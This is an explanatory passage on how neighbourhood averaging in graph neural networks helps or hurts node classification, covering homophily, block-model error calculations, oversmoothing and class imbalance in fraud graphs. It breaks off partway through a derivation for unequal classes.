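# Neighbourhood averaging in graph neural networks and its failure under distribution shift

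## What does a graph neural network compute when it averages over neighbours?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as people and their friendships, scientific papers and the papers they cite, or payments and the money that passes between them. It predicts something about each item from the item's own record and the records of the items linked to it. *A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction* (Platonov, Bazhenov and colleagues, 2026) lists fraud detection, product recommendation and the prediction of arrival times among its large-scale industrial uses. Most such models combine the records by some kind of averaging, which tends to help when linked items resemble one another and can do harm when they do not. Linked items that were similar during training may no longer be similar a year later.

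### A handful of payments

A graph is a network of items, called nodes, joined by links, called edges. *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (Tanis, Giannella and colleagues, 2024) defines an attributed graph as a set of nodes, a table showing which pairs of nodes are joined by an edge, and a list of numbers for each node. For example, the nodes could be five payments in a company's records, with an edge between two payments when money received in one is paid out in the other.

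| Payment | Amount | Recipients | Label | Linked to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | illicit | B, C, D |
| B | 6 | 2 | illicit | A |
| C | 2 | 3 | licit | A |
| D | 1 | 4 | licit | A, E |
| E | 2 | 4 | licit | D |

A payment's features are its amount and number of recipients, and its label is "licit" or "illicit". The figures are invented, but the example is modelled on a real dataset. Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, released a graph of 203,769 Bitcoin transactions joined by 234,355 flows of currency, with 166 features for each transaction. A transaction is labelled illicit if whoever initiated it belongs to a category such as scams or ransomware. Only about 23 per cent of the transactions are labelled. Node classification is the task of predicting the missing labels from the features, the edges and the existing labels.

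### One layer of message passing

For each node the model stores a list of numbers, the node's representation, which starts out as the node's features. Message passing is the step that updates it. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight published models fit one pair of formulas:

$$m_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_u, e_{vu}), \qquad h_v^{\text{new}} = U(h_v, m_v)$$

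Here $h_v$ is the current representation of node $v$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{vu}$ is any data the edge carries, such as the size of a flow. The function $M$ turns each neighbour's representation into a message, the sum pools the messages, and $U$ combines the result with the node's own representation. Training fits $M$ and $U$ to the data. Neighbours have no natural order, so the pooling has to give the same result in any order, as a sum or a mean does.

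Each round of averaging is called a layer. In the second layer, A's neighbours pass on what they gathered in the first, so information from E, two steps away, reaches A through D. Most models use about two layers. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, found that a second layer improved accuracy by around 10 to 15 per cent on average and that further layers added at most 5 per cent.

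### Three kinds of average

The graph convolutional network, GraphSAGE and graph attention are three versions of the layer that are often used as benchmarks and as parts of larger models. They date from 2016 and 2017 and remain hard to beat. Platonov and colleagues tuned all three carefully and compared them with nine graph foundation models, large pretrained models meant to work on many different graphs. Six of the nine always lost. The other three usually won but need more computation for each prediction, and the best of them, GraphPFN, includes message passing.

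Payment A has features (7, 1) and three neighbours, B (6, 2), C (2, 3) and D (1, 4). The plain mean over A and its neighbours is (7 + 6 + 2 + 1)/4 = 4 for the amount and (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 for the recipients. Averaging therefore moves A's representation from (7, 1) to (4, 2.5), partway toward its two licit neighbours.

The graph convolutional network, which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, computes nearly this:

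$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_v d_u}}\, W h_u\Big)$$

$W$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The count $d_v$ is the number of $v$'s neighbours plus one, because the node also counts as its own neighbour. The counts are 4 for A, 2 for B, 2 for C and 3 for D, so the four payments enter A's result with weights 0.25, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.29. If $W$ leaves the numbers unchanged, the result is (4.87, 3.17). The weights add up to 1.25, so this is a weighted mean multiplied by a factor that depends on how many links the nodes have. Dividing out this factor gives (3.91, 2.55), which is very close to the plain mean. Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues (2022) therefore analyse graph convolution as a plain mean in *Graph Attention Retrospective* and state that the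 difference does not affect their conclusions about the original network.

The layer multiplies every term by the same $W$ and adds A's own numbers to its neighbours' numbers, so nothing later in the layer can separate them. One limiting assumption Kipf and Welling list is that a node's link to itself counts no more than a link to a neighbour, and they suggest a learned parameter that would change the balance.

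GraphSAGE, the model of Hamilton and colleagues, keeps the two apart. In its mean version the layer is

$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \sigma\big(W\,[\,h_v \,\|\, \text{mean}_{u \in N(v)}\, h_u\,]\big)$$

where $\|$ means that one list follows the other. The neighbours' mean for A is (3, 3), so $W$ multiplies the four numbers (7, 1, 3, 3). Half of $W$ applies to A's own features and half to the neighbours' mean. Training can therefore shrink the second half to nothing, or give it a negative sign, which turns the layer into a comparison of the node with its surroundings. In supervised training on all three of Hamilton and colleagues' datasets this version beat a variant that mixed everything into one mean. To save computation they also drew a fixed number of neighbours at random, 25 at one step and 10 at the other.

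The third version replaces equal weights with learned ones. In *Graph Attention Networks* (2017), Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues score every neighbour, and the node itself, with a small neural network, and then convert the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$\alpha_{vu} = \frac{\exp(s_{vu})}{\sum_{k \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \exp(s_{vk})}, \qquad h_v^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \alpha_{vu}\, W h_u\Big)$$

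The score $s_{vu}$ depends on the representations of both $v$ and $u$. Suppose training has produced a scoring rule that gives 1 to A and B and 0 to C and D. The weights are then about 0.37, 0.37, 0.13 and 0.13, and A's new representation is (5.16, 2.04), which is closer to A's own features than the plain mean is. This advantage depends on the features being good enough to tell the neighbours apart. Fountoulakis and colleagues proved, for a simple random-graph model, that when the two classes have similar features, most of the weights are nearly equal, so attention does roughly what the plain mean does.

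### Fixed weights, new neighbours

After the last layer, the model converts each representation into a probability for each label. Training adjusts $W$, and the scoring rule if the model uses attention, to reduce the error between these probabilities and the known labels. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the neighbours in the formula come from whatever graph the user supplies.

Suppose the trained rule flags a payment as illicit when the first number of its representation exceeds the second by more than 1. With the plain mean, A's representation is (4, 2.5), so the rule flags it. (The rule also wrongly flags C, because C's only neighbour is A.) Some months later, a payment arrives with the same features as A, (7, 1), and two neighbours with the same features as C and D. In place of B, it has a licit neighbour with features (3, 5). Its mean is (3.25, 3.25), so the rule does not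 flag it, even though its own features and the model's weights are the same as they were for A.

In GraphSAGE, the first half of the input would still be (7, 1), so the damage depends on how much weight training gave the other half. Graph attention recomputes its weights for each new neighbour, so it can adapt somewhat, but the rule for computing them is fixed after training.

The graph's edges thus act as an assumption built into the model. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) uses the term "relational inductive bias" for anything in a learning method that constrains how entities may relate and interact. Kipf and Welling had set out to weaken such an assumption. Earlier methods added a training penalty that pushed linked nodes toward the same output, and Kipf and Welling objected that linked nodes need not be similar. Their network drops the penalty, but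 its layers still average over every edge they receive, and the weights applied to that average are learned from the training graph.

### Graph-free models

A graph-free model uses no edges and classifies each node from its feature vector alone. The simplest one to compare with is the multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network that keeps the $W$ and $\sigma$ of a graph convolutional network but leaves out the averaging. Kipf and Welling compared the two on three citation networks, with 20 labelled papers per subject for training. Using the edges raised the share of test papers classified correctly from 55.1 to 81.5 per cent on Cora, from 46.5 to 70.3 on Citeseer and from 71.4 to 79.0 on Pubmed. Papers mostly cite papers in their own field and labels were scarce, so the setting was about as favourable to averaging as it could be.

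Graph-free models also include methods built on decision trees. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, while gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before. *GraphLand* (Bazhenov, 2024) describes gradient-boosted trees as popular in industry and finds that they can sometimes compete very strongly with graph networks if their input includes features computed from the graph. Models given such features are not entirely graph-free. In the Bitcoin data, 72 of the 166 features summarise a transaction's immediate neighbours, so a random forest that does not use the edges can still use information about those neighbours.

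### Homophily and the class prior

Whether averaging helps depends largely on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label. The opposite tendency is heterophily. Citation networks are homophilic, while Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures*, give supply chains as a heterophilic case, since suppliers link to manufacturers and seldom to other suppliers. A single node's homophily is the share of its neighbours that have the same label as it does, which is one third for payment A. Node homophily is the average of this share over all nodes, which is 0.57 for the five payments. Edge homophily is the share of edges that join nodes with the same label, here two out of four, or 0.5.

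These figures mean little without the class prior, the proportion of nodes that belong to each class. Mironov and Prokhorenkova describe two graphs of 100 nodes with purely random edges, one with classes of 50 and 50 nodes and the other with classes of 98 and 2. Edge homophily is 0.5 in the first and 0.9608 in the second, although the labels are unrelated to the links in both. The high value comes almost entirely from links between majority nodes, while on average only about 2 per cent of a minority node's links lead to its own class. Fraud is usually rare, so a fraud graph can have high overall homophily even when its fraudulent nodes link almost entirely to honest ones.

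### Scoring a detector of rare cases

Rarity also spoils accuracy as a score, because a detector that flags nothing is right 98 per cent of the time when 2 per cent of payments are fraudulent. Researchers therefore report precision, the share of flagged nodes that really belong to the rare class, and recall, the share of the rare class that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

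F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than the ordinary mean is. Weber and colleagues' graph convolutional network had a precision of 0.812 and a recall of 0.512 on illicit transactions, which gives an F1 of 0.628, while the ordinary mean would be 0.662.

F1 depends on the class prior, so it can change between two periods even if the detector performs equally well on each class. For example, if 100 of 1,000 payments are illicit, a detector that catches 60 per cent of the illicit ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest makes 60 correct flags and 18 wrong ones, for a precision of 0.77 and an F1 of 0.67. If only 10 of the 1,000 are illicit, the same rates yield 6 correct flags and about 20 wrong ones, so precision drops to 0.23 and F1 halves to 0.34. A fall in F1 alone is therefore weak evidence that anything has gone wrong inside a model.

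### What training has access to

Researchers train graph networks in two ways, and the difference matters for how a model will perform with new neighbours. *Graph Representation Learning and Its Applications to Integer-valued Parameter Estimation* (2026) defines transductive training as training on one graph that already contains the test nodes. Their labels stay hidden, but their features and edges are used in message passing. Kipf and Welling trained this way. Inductive training leaves out the test nodes and their edges, so the model processes them only at test time. Hamilton and colleagues trained on the first 20 days of a month of Reddit posts and tested on the remaining days. In another experiment, they trained on protein networks from 20 human tissues and tested on networks from two others.

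A transductive score is a reasonable measure when the graph is already complete, as with an archive of papers where some subject labels are missing. A fraud detector works on payments made after its training ended, so the inductive score is the relevant one.

Researchers do not always agree on whether an experiment is inductive or transductive. Weber and colleagues call their training inductive because they trained on earlier transactions and tested on later ones. Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, classes the same experiment as transductive and proposes a stricter protocol that trains only on the part of the graph from the training period. Maganti objects to the common shortcut of passing the whole graph through the model and excluding the test nodes only from the error calculation. Statistics from the later period can then reach the model through operations such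 as batch normalisation, which rescales numbers using averages over all the nodes in a pass.

Even the strictest protocol determines only what data the model receives during training. After training, new payments keep arriving with their own counterparties, and the layer averages over those counterparties in the same way. What happens to the model's predictions when these neighbours differ from those in the training graph?

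## When does averaging over neighbours remove noise, and when does it remove signal?

Averaging over neighbours cancels some of the random variation in a node's features, but it also blends in features from any other classes nearby. Which effect matters more depends on how many neighbours the node has and how many of them share its label. We can work out both effects with a short calculation on a simple random graph, before considering what happens when the neighbours change.

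### The block model

The contextual stochastic block model generates a random graph in which each node has a class and a feature vector. In its simplest version, $n$ nodes are split equally between two classes. Two nodes are connected with probability $p$ if they are in the same class and $q$ if they are in different classes. Each node's feature vector is the mean of its class plus Gaussian noise drawn independently for each node.

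Suppose $n$ is 1,000, $p$ is 0.018 and $q$ is 0.002. A node has about 500 potential neighbours in each class, so on average it has roughly nine neighbours in its own class and one in the other. In general, the expected number of neighbours is $d = n(p+q)/2$, here 10, and the expected share with the node's own label is $h = p/(p+q)$, here 0.9.

In a simple example, every node has a single feature, with mean +1 in the plus class and −1 in the minus class, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Without the edges, the best rule is to classify a node as plus if its feature is above zero. This rule misclassifies a plus node when the noise falls below −1, which happens 15.9 per cent of the time, and it misclassifies minus nodes equally often.

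### One step of averaging

Now replace each node's feature with the mean of its neighbours' features, leaving out the node itself for the moment. A plus node's neighbours are plus with probability $h$ and minus with probability $1-h$, so the expected mean is

$$h \cdot (+1) + (1-h) \cdot (-1) = 2h - 1 = \frac{p-q}{p+q}$$

For a minus node it is $-(2h-1)$. Averaging therefore shrinks the centroid gap, the distance between the two classes' average representations, from 2 to $2(2h-1)$.

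The spread shrinks as well. A single neighbour's feature varies for two reasons. One is the noise, with variance 1. The other is that the neighbour's class is itself random: the class mean is +1 with probability $h$ and −1 otherwise, which has variance $4h(1-h)$. Averaging $d$ independent neighbours divides the total by $d$:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1 + 4h(1-h)}{d}$$

The error is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $-z$, where $z$ is the new class mean divided by the new standard deviation.

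| $h$ | $d$ | Class mean | Variance | Standard deviation | $z$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no graph | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15.9% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 | 1.36/10 = 0.136 | 0.369 | 2.17 | 1.5% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.96/10 = 0.196 | 0.443 | 0.45 | 32.6% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.36/2 = 0.68 | 0.825 | 0.97 | 16.6% |

These figures rely on a Gaussian approximation to the neighbours' mean. Summing over every possible number of same-class neighbours instead gives 1.8, 32.4 and 16.3 per cent, so the approximation introduces little error.

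Compared with ignoring the graph, averaging over ten neighbours that are 90 per cent pure moves the classes slightly closer together, but it cuts the spread around each by almost two thirds and reduces the error to about a tenth. With ten neighbours that are 60 per cent pure, the spread is nearly as small, but the class means are only 0.4 apart and the error is double that of ignoring the graph. In the last row, the neighbourhoods are again 90 per cent pure, but there are only two neighbours to average, and the error is slightly higher than without the graph.

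### How many neighbours are enough?

Averaging pays when the new $z$ is larger than the old one. Let $s$ be the distance from a class mean to the midpoint between the classes, in units of the noise's standard deviation. It is 1 in the example. The condition is then

$$d > \frac{1 + 4h(1-h)s^2}{(2h-1)^2}$$

For $s = 1$, averaging breaks even when neighbourhoods are 91 per cent pure with two neighbours, 85 per cent with three, 79 per cent with five, 71 per cent with ten and 60 per cent with fifty. A single neighbour can at best match the node's own feature. Sparse graphs therefore need much purer neighbourhoods than dense ones, and payment graphs tend to be sparse. The Bitcoin data, for example, have about 1.15 edges per transaction, or an average of 2.3 neighbours each.

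In *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?*, Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021) derive a simpler threshold, $d > (p+q)^2/(p-q)^2$. It lacks the second term in the numerator because they leave out the variance that comes from the neighbours' random labels. For $p = 9q$ their formula gives 1.56 (they print 1.23), so they conclude that nodes with two neighbours benefit, but the fuller calculation puts the threshold at 2.1. The missing term adds at most 6 per cent when the features are weak ($s = 0.25$), but at $s = 2$ and $h = 0.9$ it raises the threshold to 3.8 neighbours. The better the features already are, the more neighbours averaging needs to improve on them.

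### Keeping the node's own feature

Graph convolution and GraphSAGE also use the node's own feature. The "Node and neighbours" column below takes the plain mean of the node's feature and its neighbours' features, as graph convolution roughly does. The last column uses the best possible weighting of the node's own feature and the neighbours' mean, which gives a squared $z$ equal to the sum of their separate squared $z$ values.

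| $h$ | $d$ | Neighbours only | Node and neighbours | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 16.6% | 8.9% | 8.2% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 32.6% | 25.4% | 13.6% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.5% | 3.3% | 0.8% |

Including the node itself in the average nearly halves the error when it has only two neighbours, so the purity thresholds above are too strict for a network that does this. At $h = 0.6$, however, the error is still well above the 15.9 per cent from the node's feature alone. The best weighting never does worse than the feature alone, but the network has to learn it in training.

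Chanpuriya and Musco (2022), in *Simplified Graph Convolution with Heterophily*, simulated these same settings (1,000 nodes, means of ±1, noise of 1, ten neighbours) across the full range of $h$, but with two rounds of averaging. They compared plain averaging, with the node included, against a method that fits a separate weight for each round. Both could do worse than the raw feature when the links carried little information about the classes. Plain averaging also gained much less on strongly heterophilic graphs than on homophilic ones. This may be because the node's own feature partly cancels its neighbours' features when most of them belong to the other class, as in the last row of the table.

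### A gain of about the square root of the degree

The arithmetic so far gives the error for a single node. Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021), in *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*, study when the data meet a stricter condition, linear separability, which means that a flat boundary can put every labelled node on the correct side.

The raw features are almost never linearly separable if the distance between the class means is at most a constant multiple of the noise level. After one round of averaging over $d$ neighbours, a distance of a little more than $1/\sqrt{d}$ times the noise level is enough, and below about $1/\sqrt{d}$ times the noise level the averaged features are not separable either. With 100 neighbours per node, averaging therefore lets a linear classifier separate classes that are roughly ten times closer together, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

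The proof rests on the two effects above. The means approach each other by the factor $(p-q)/(p+q)$, while the noise falls by $\sqrt{d}$, so a plane halfway between the new means separates the classes once the noise is small enough. This requires the factor to stay clear of zero as the graph grows and the number of neighbours to grow faster than the square of $\log n$. Very sparse graphs lie outside the theorem. Baranwal and colleagues also warn that averaging can do harm when the graph is noisy and the features are clean. (The result extends to test graphs with other values of $p$ and $q$, as long as same-class links still clearly predominate.)

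The square-root reduction in noise requires the neighbours' noise to be independent. Real neighbours often resemble each other in ways unrelated to their class, as two papers by the same research group might. If the noise of each pair of neighbours has a correlation of 0.2, the noise variance of the mean of ten neighbours is 0.28 instead of 0.1. In the example with $h = 0.9$, this raises the error from 1.5 to about 7.7 per cent.

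Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Distribution on Graph Topology Mediates the Effect of Graph Convolution*, tested the effect on real graphs by shuffling feature vectors among nodes of the same class. This removes any resemblance between neighbours beyond what their classes explain, but preserves the labels, the edges and the relation between features and classes. Shuffling did not change the performance of a multilayer perceptron. GCNII, a deep graph network, gained an average of 4 percentage points on 12 graphs with high homophily, with a largest gain of 10, but an average of only 0.5 points on 12 graphs with low homophily. Averaging therefore removes less noise on real homophilic graphs than the block model predicts, though the resemblance beyond class is small in most of the benchmarks they measured.

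### More layers

A second layer averages the averages, so the centroid gap is multiplied by $2h-1$ again. With $h = 0.9$, the gap falls to 80 per cent of its original size after one layer, 64 per cent after two and 51 per cent after three. With $h = 0.6$, it falls to 20, 4 and 0.8 per cent. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, call this shrinkage the mixing effect and the fall in noise the denoising effect. They define oversmoothing as the point at which mixing overtakes denoising and more layers make the classes harder to tell apart.

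Mixing continues at the same rate with each added layer, but denoising slows because a node's noise falls when its average takes in new nodes, and their number is limited. Wu and colleagues prove that each of the first few layers divides the noise variance by a factor on the order of the number of neighbours, and that the variance can never fall below $1/n$ of its starting value. In the example, each node has ten neighbours, so about three layers reach all 1,000 nodes ($10^3$). Further layers reduce separation and remove almost no noise.

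The useful depth therefore grows very slowly with the size of the graph, at most in proportion to $\log n / \log \log n$. For a million nodes, Wu and colleagues put this at about 8, while natural logarithms give about 5. Both figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the theorem doesn't specify the constant. In simulations on graphs of 2,000 nodes, the depth at which $z$ was predicted to peak closely matched the depth that worked best, and graphs with a larger share of same-class links tolerated more layers.

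One common remedy is to mix a fixed share of the original features back in at each layer. This is a version of personalised PageRank, a method for ranking nodes by their closeness to a starting node. If the share is 10 per cent and $h = 0.9$, the gap never falls below about 36 per cent of its original size at any depth. But the mixing also adds the node's own noise back at each layer. Wu and colleagues found that such networks held up better at great depth but still did best when shallow. On large graphs or graphs with strong communities, they never reached the accuracy of plain averaging at its best depth.

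Some of what researchers have called oversmoothing is a training problem. In theory, a learned weight in each layer should not affect the block-model results, because it scales the gap between classes and the noise together. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, however, networks with weights got worse after far fewer layers than networks without them. Wider layers removed this difference on synthetic data, but on the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed they did so only up to about ten layers.

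*Graph Neural Networks Do Not Always Oversmooth* (Epping, René and colleagues, 2024) shows that networks with non-linear layers can avoid the collapse. If the random weights at the start of training have a large enough variance, they amplify small differences between nodes faster than averaging removes them, and the nodes' representations stay distinct at any depth. Networks of more than 1,000 layers could still classify nodes in the block model. On Cora, networks with over 100 layers matched the accuracy that Kipf and Welling had reported for a shallow one, so the extra depth did not improve accuracy. When the variance is far above the level needed to prevent collapse, the representations reflect the shape of the graph and lose the input features.

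### Heterophily and the uninformative middle

If $h$ is 0.1 instead of 0.9, then $2h-1$ is −0.8, so the plus nodes average −0.8 and the minus nodes +0.8. The two classes have swapped places, but they are as far apart as before and equally noisy, so a classifier trained on these averages only has to learn the opposite sign. The worst case is $h = 0.5$, where both classes average zero and no number of neighbours helps.

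Ma and colleagues generalise this to any number of classes. They assume that the labels of a node's neighbours are drawn from a distribution that is the same for every node in a class. All nodes in a class then have the same expected representation after averaging, and the probability that a node's representation is more than a given distance from it falls exponentially with the number of neighbours. Averaging therefore separates classes whose neighbour label distributions differ enough, whether or not nodes tend to link to others of their own class.

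They tested this by adding edges to Cora, whose papers belong to seven subjects. Each new edge joined papers from different subjects according to a fixed rule. For instance, papers in one subject linked half the time to a second subject and half to a third. As the share of same-subject edges fell from 0.81, the accuracy of a graph convolutional network first dropped and then recovered. At a share of 0.25 it reached 86 per cent, higher than on the original graph. When the new edges joined subjects at random, accuracy only fell. The rule used the true labels of all the papers, including those in the test set, so every new edge carried information about them. The experiment shows that a network can exploit a consistent heterophilic pattern, but it did not measure how often real graphs have one.

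The evidence from real heterophilic graphs is mixed. On Chameleon and Squirrel, two networks of Wikipedia pages joined by hyperlinks, Ma and colleagues' graph convolutional network classified 68.0 and 54.5 per cent of the pages correctly, against 48.1 and 31.7 per cent for a multilayer perceptron. The perceptron was more accurate on four other heterophilic graphs, including Actor, a network of film actors in which neighbourhoods look almost as similar between classes as within them. The graph convolutional network's two successes are weak evidence because both graphs contain duplicate nodes that leak information from the training set to the test set, as Rubin, Loomba and Jones (2025) point out in *Limits of message passing for node classification*.

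With $k$ classes of equal size and links to other classes spread evenly over them, the factor $2h-1$ becomes $(kh-1)/(k-1)$. This is zero at $h = 1/k$, so for seven classes the uninformative point is a same-label share of about 14 per cent, and a share of 50 per cent is quite informative. Researchers call the dip in accuracy around $h = 1/k$ the "mid-homophily pitfall".

### Nodes that do not fit their graph

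Graphs with the same average homophily can have very different neighbourhoods. Two versions of the earlier example, with ten neighbours per node and means of ±1, both have an average homophily of 0.9. In the first, every node has exactly nine neighbours of its own class. In the second, nine nodes in ten have only neighbours of their own class, and the tenth has only neighbours of the other class. A classifier that uses the neighbours' mean misclassifies 0.6 per cent of the nodes in the first graph and 10.1 per cent in the second, because it gets almost every node with neighbours of the other class wrong.

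Zheng, Luan and Chen (2024), in *What Is Missing In Homophily?*, measure how much the distribution of neighbours' labels varies among nodes of the same class. They combine this with ordinary homophily and the dependence between neighbours' features. On 31 real datasets, the combined measure tracked the performance of graph networks more closely than any of 17 existing measures that capture only one of these aspects.

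*Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines how the atypical nodes fare. It groups the test nodes of four graphs by the share of neighbours with the same label and compares a graph convolutional network with two graph-free models, an ordinary perceptron and a perceptron trained to imitate a graph network's predictions. The second makes the comparison fairer because ordinary perceptrons are often much weaker overall. On the two homophilic graphs, the graph network was better overall, but both perceptrons beat it on nodes whose same-label share was below 0.4. On the two heterophilic graphs, the perceptrons often beat it on the homophilic nodes, although the ordinary perceptron lost on every group in Chameleon.

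The block model explains this if it contains both kinds of node. Suppose that most plus nodes have $h = 0.9$ and a few have $h = 0.1$, and that both groups have the same feature distribution before averaging. After averaging, the typical plus nodes centre on +0.8 and the atypical ones on −0.8, where the typical minus nodes also centre. Most training nodes are typical, so the classifier learns to label nodes near −0.8 as minus. In general, averaging separates the centroids of two groups within a class by the difference in their homophily times the original gap between the class centroids.

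Mao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error for any group of test nodes. The limit grows with the distance between the group's averaged features and those of the nearest training nodes, and with the difference in homophily between the group and the training set. It contains unspecified constants, so it cannot be used to predict accuracy. But when they sorted test nodes into five groups by the sum of the two quantities, the accuracy of five kinds of graph network fell clearly from the first group to the last. When they sorted by the difference in homophily alone, accuracy showed no clear trend over the first three groups.

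In a harder test, they trained on typical nodes only and tested on atypical ones.

| Model and test nodes | Pubmed | ogbn-arxiv | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolution, random nodes | 89.2 | 73.0 | 58.1 | 75.1 |
| Graph convolution, atypical nodes | 51.0 | 34.9 | 32.1 | 43.4 |
| Perceptron, atypical nodes | 68.4 | 33.2 | 24.6 | 34.8 |
| GCNII, atypical nodes | 67.8 | 36.8 | 37.2 | 41.3 |

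The figures are percentages of nodes classified correctly, and ogbn-arxiv is a large citation network. The graph convolutional network lost between 26 and 38 points, but the ordinary perceptron beat it on the atypical nodes only on Pubmed. The perceptron's scores on Squirrel and Chameleon are also lower than the 31.7 and 48.1 that Ma and colleagues' perceptron achieved on random nodes. The two studies split the data differently, but the gap suggests that atypical nodes are also harder to classify from their features, so averaging probably causes only part of the loss.

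Deeper networks such as GCNII did better than the plain one mostly on atypical nodes, and slightly worse on typical ones. Mao and colleagues attribute the gain to the wider neighbourhood, because two or more steps away, the surroundings of an atypical node look more like those of the training nodes.

### A signal-to-noise ratio for each node

Rubin and colleagues turn the trade-off into a formula that one can apply to a single node before training anything. They split a node's features into three parts: a class mean, a random shift that affects all nodes alike, and noise that is particular to the node. Call their variances $\sigma^2$, $\phi^2$ and $\psi^2$. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance in a node's final representation that comes from the class means, divided by the variance from the other two parts. For a network without non-linear functions, let $w_j$ be the total weight with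 which node $j$'s features reach the node in question. Then

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\phi^2 + \psi^2} \cdot \frac{c}{\rho\,\eta + (1-\rho)\,\tau}$$

where $\rho = \psi^2/(\phi^2+\psi^2)$ is the share of the disturbance that is particular to each node, $\eta = \sum_j w_j^2$ and $\tau = (\sum_j w_j)^2$. The term $c$ is the sum of $w_j w_k$ over all pairs of nodes that belong to the same class. The first fraction is the ratio in the raw features, and a graph-free network cannot improve on it, at least to a first approximation. Message passing helps a node if the second fraction is greater than 1.

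For one round of averaging over $d$ neighbours, every weight is $1/d$, so $\tau = 1$, $\eta = 1/d$ and $c = h^2 + (1-h)^2$. With ten neighbours and $\rho = 0.5$, the second fraction is 0.82/0.55 = 1.49 for $h = 0.9$ and 0.52/0.55 = 0.95 for $h = 0.6$. Averaging therefore helps at $h = 0.9$ and hurts at $h = 0.6$, which agrees with the block-model example.

Rubin and colleagues call a node with a low $c$ a class bottleneck. Messages from different classes meet and interfere at such a node. A narrow passage between two parts of the graph does less harm if all the messages passing through it come from one class. The average of $c$ over all nodes measures how well nodes of the same class connect over paths of twice the network's depth. For non-linear networks whose messages depend only on the sender, the same quantity gives an upper limit on how strongly the output can respond to the class means.

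The ratio can overstate how much averaging helps classification. With two classes, $c = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2h-1)^2$. The second term comes from the difference between the class means and vanishes at $h = 0.5$. The first term comes from their average, which is the same for both classes and so can't help tell them apart, but the ratio includes it as signal. If nearly all the noise is particular to each node, say $\rho = 0.9$, then ten neighbours with $h = 0.5$ give a ratio of $0.5/0.19 \approx 2.6$, which looks like a large improvement even though the neighbours' mean carries no information about the node's class.

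The tests used $\rho = 0.5$, which is outside this region. On synthetic graphs of 500 nodes with ten neighbours each, the condition correctly predicted whether a two-layer graph convolutional network would beat a graph-free network for 80 to 90 per cent of nodes. Across real graphs, the average predicted ratio rose with the graph convolutional network's accuracy, except on Chameleon and Squirrel, which contain duplicate nodes.

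Rubin and colleagues also used the theory to develop BRIDGE, a method for rebuilding graphs. BRIDGE predicts each node's class, discards all the original edges, and draws new ones so that each class links only to itself or only to one other class. It then repeats this with the improved predictions. Accuracy rose from 26.0 to 30.8 per cent on Actor and from 68.8 to 71.5 per cent on Chameleon, but hardly changed on Cora and Pubmed. On two small heterophilic graphs, Wisconsin and Texas, an older method that adjusts edges without regard to class was 5 to 7 points more accurate than BRIDGE.

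On synthetic graphs with two classes, the network's accuracy before rebuilding dipped as expected, from 91.5 per cent at $h = 0.35$ to 85.5 at $h = 0.5$, then rose to 92.1 at $h = 0.65$. After rebuilding, it was about 99 per cent throughout. The result at $h = 0.5$ is the most revealing, because the edges there are random and hold no information about the classes. Unless test labels leaked in, the features alone must have been enough to classify about 99 per cent of the nodes, and averaging over uninformative neighbours had lowered the network's accuracy by about 14 points.

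## Why does averaging pull a rare class toward the majority class?

The calculations so far assumed two classes of equal size. In a fraud graph, honest nodes far outnumber fraudulent ones, so a fraudulent node has many more honest nodes to link to than fraudulent ones. Most of its neighbours can be honest even if it is several times more likely to link to any given fraudulent node than to any given honest one. Averaging then moves the fraudulent nodes' representations a long way toward those of the honest nodes, while the honest nodes' representations barely change.

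### The block model with unequal classes

Let $\pi$ be the class prior of the minority, and let $p$ and $q$ again be the probabilities of a link within a class and between classes. A minority node has on average $n\pi p$ neighbours in its own class and $n(1-\pi)q$ in the majority. The share with the node's own label is therefore

$$h_{\min} = \frac{\pi p}{\pi p + (1-\pi) q}, \qquad h_{\text{maj}} = \frac{(1-\pi) p}{(1-\pi) p + \pi q}$$

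for minority and majority nodes respectively. Both equal $p/(p+q)$ when the classes are the same size.

Averaging over neighbours turns the minority centroid $\mu_{\min}$ into

$$h_{\min}\,\mu_{\min} + (1-h_{\min})\,\mu_{\text{maj}} = \mu_{\min} + (1-h_{\min})(\mu_{\text{maj}} - \mu_{\min})$$

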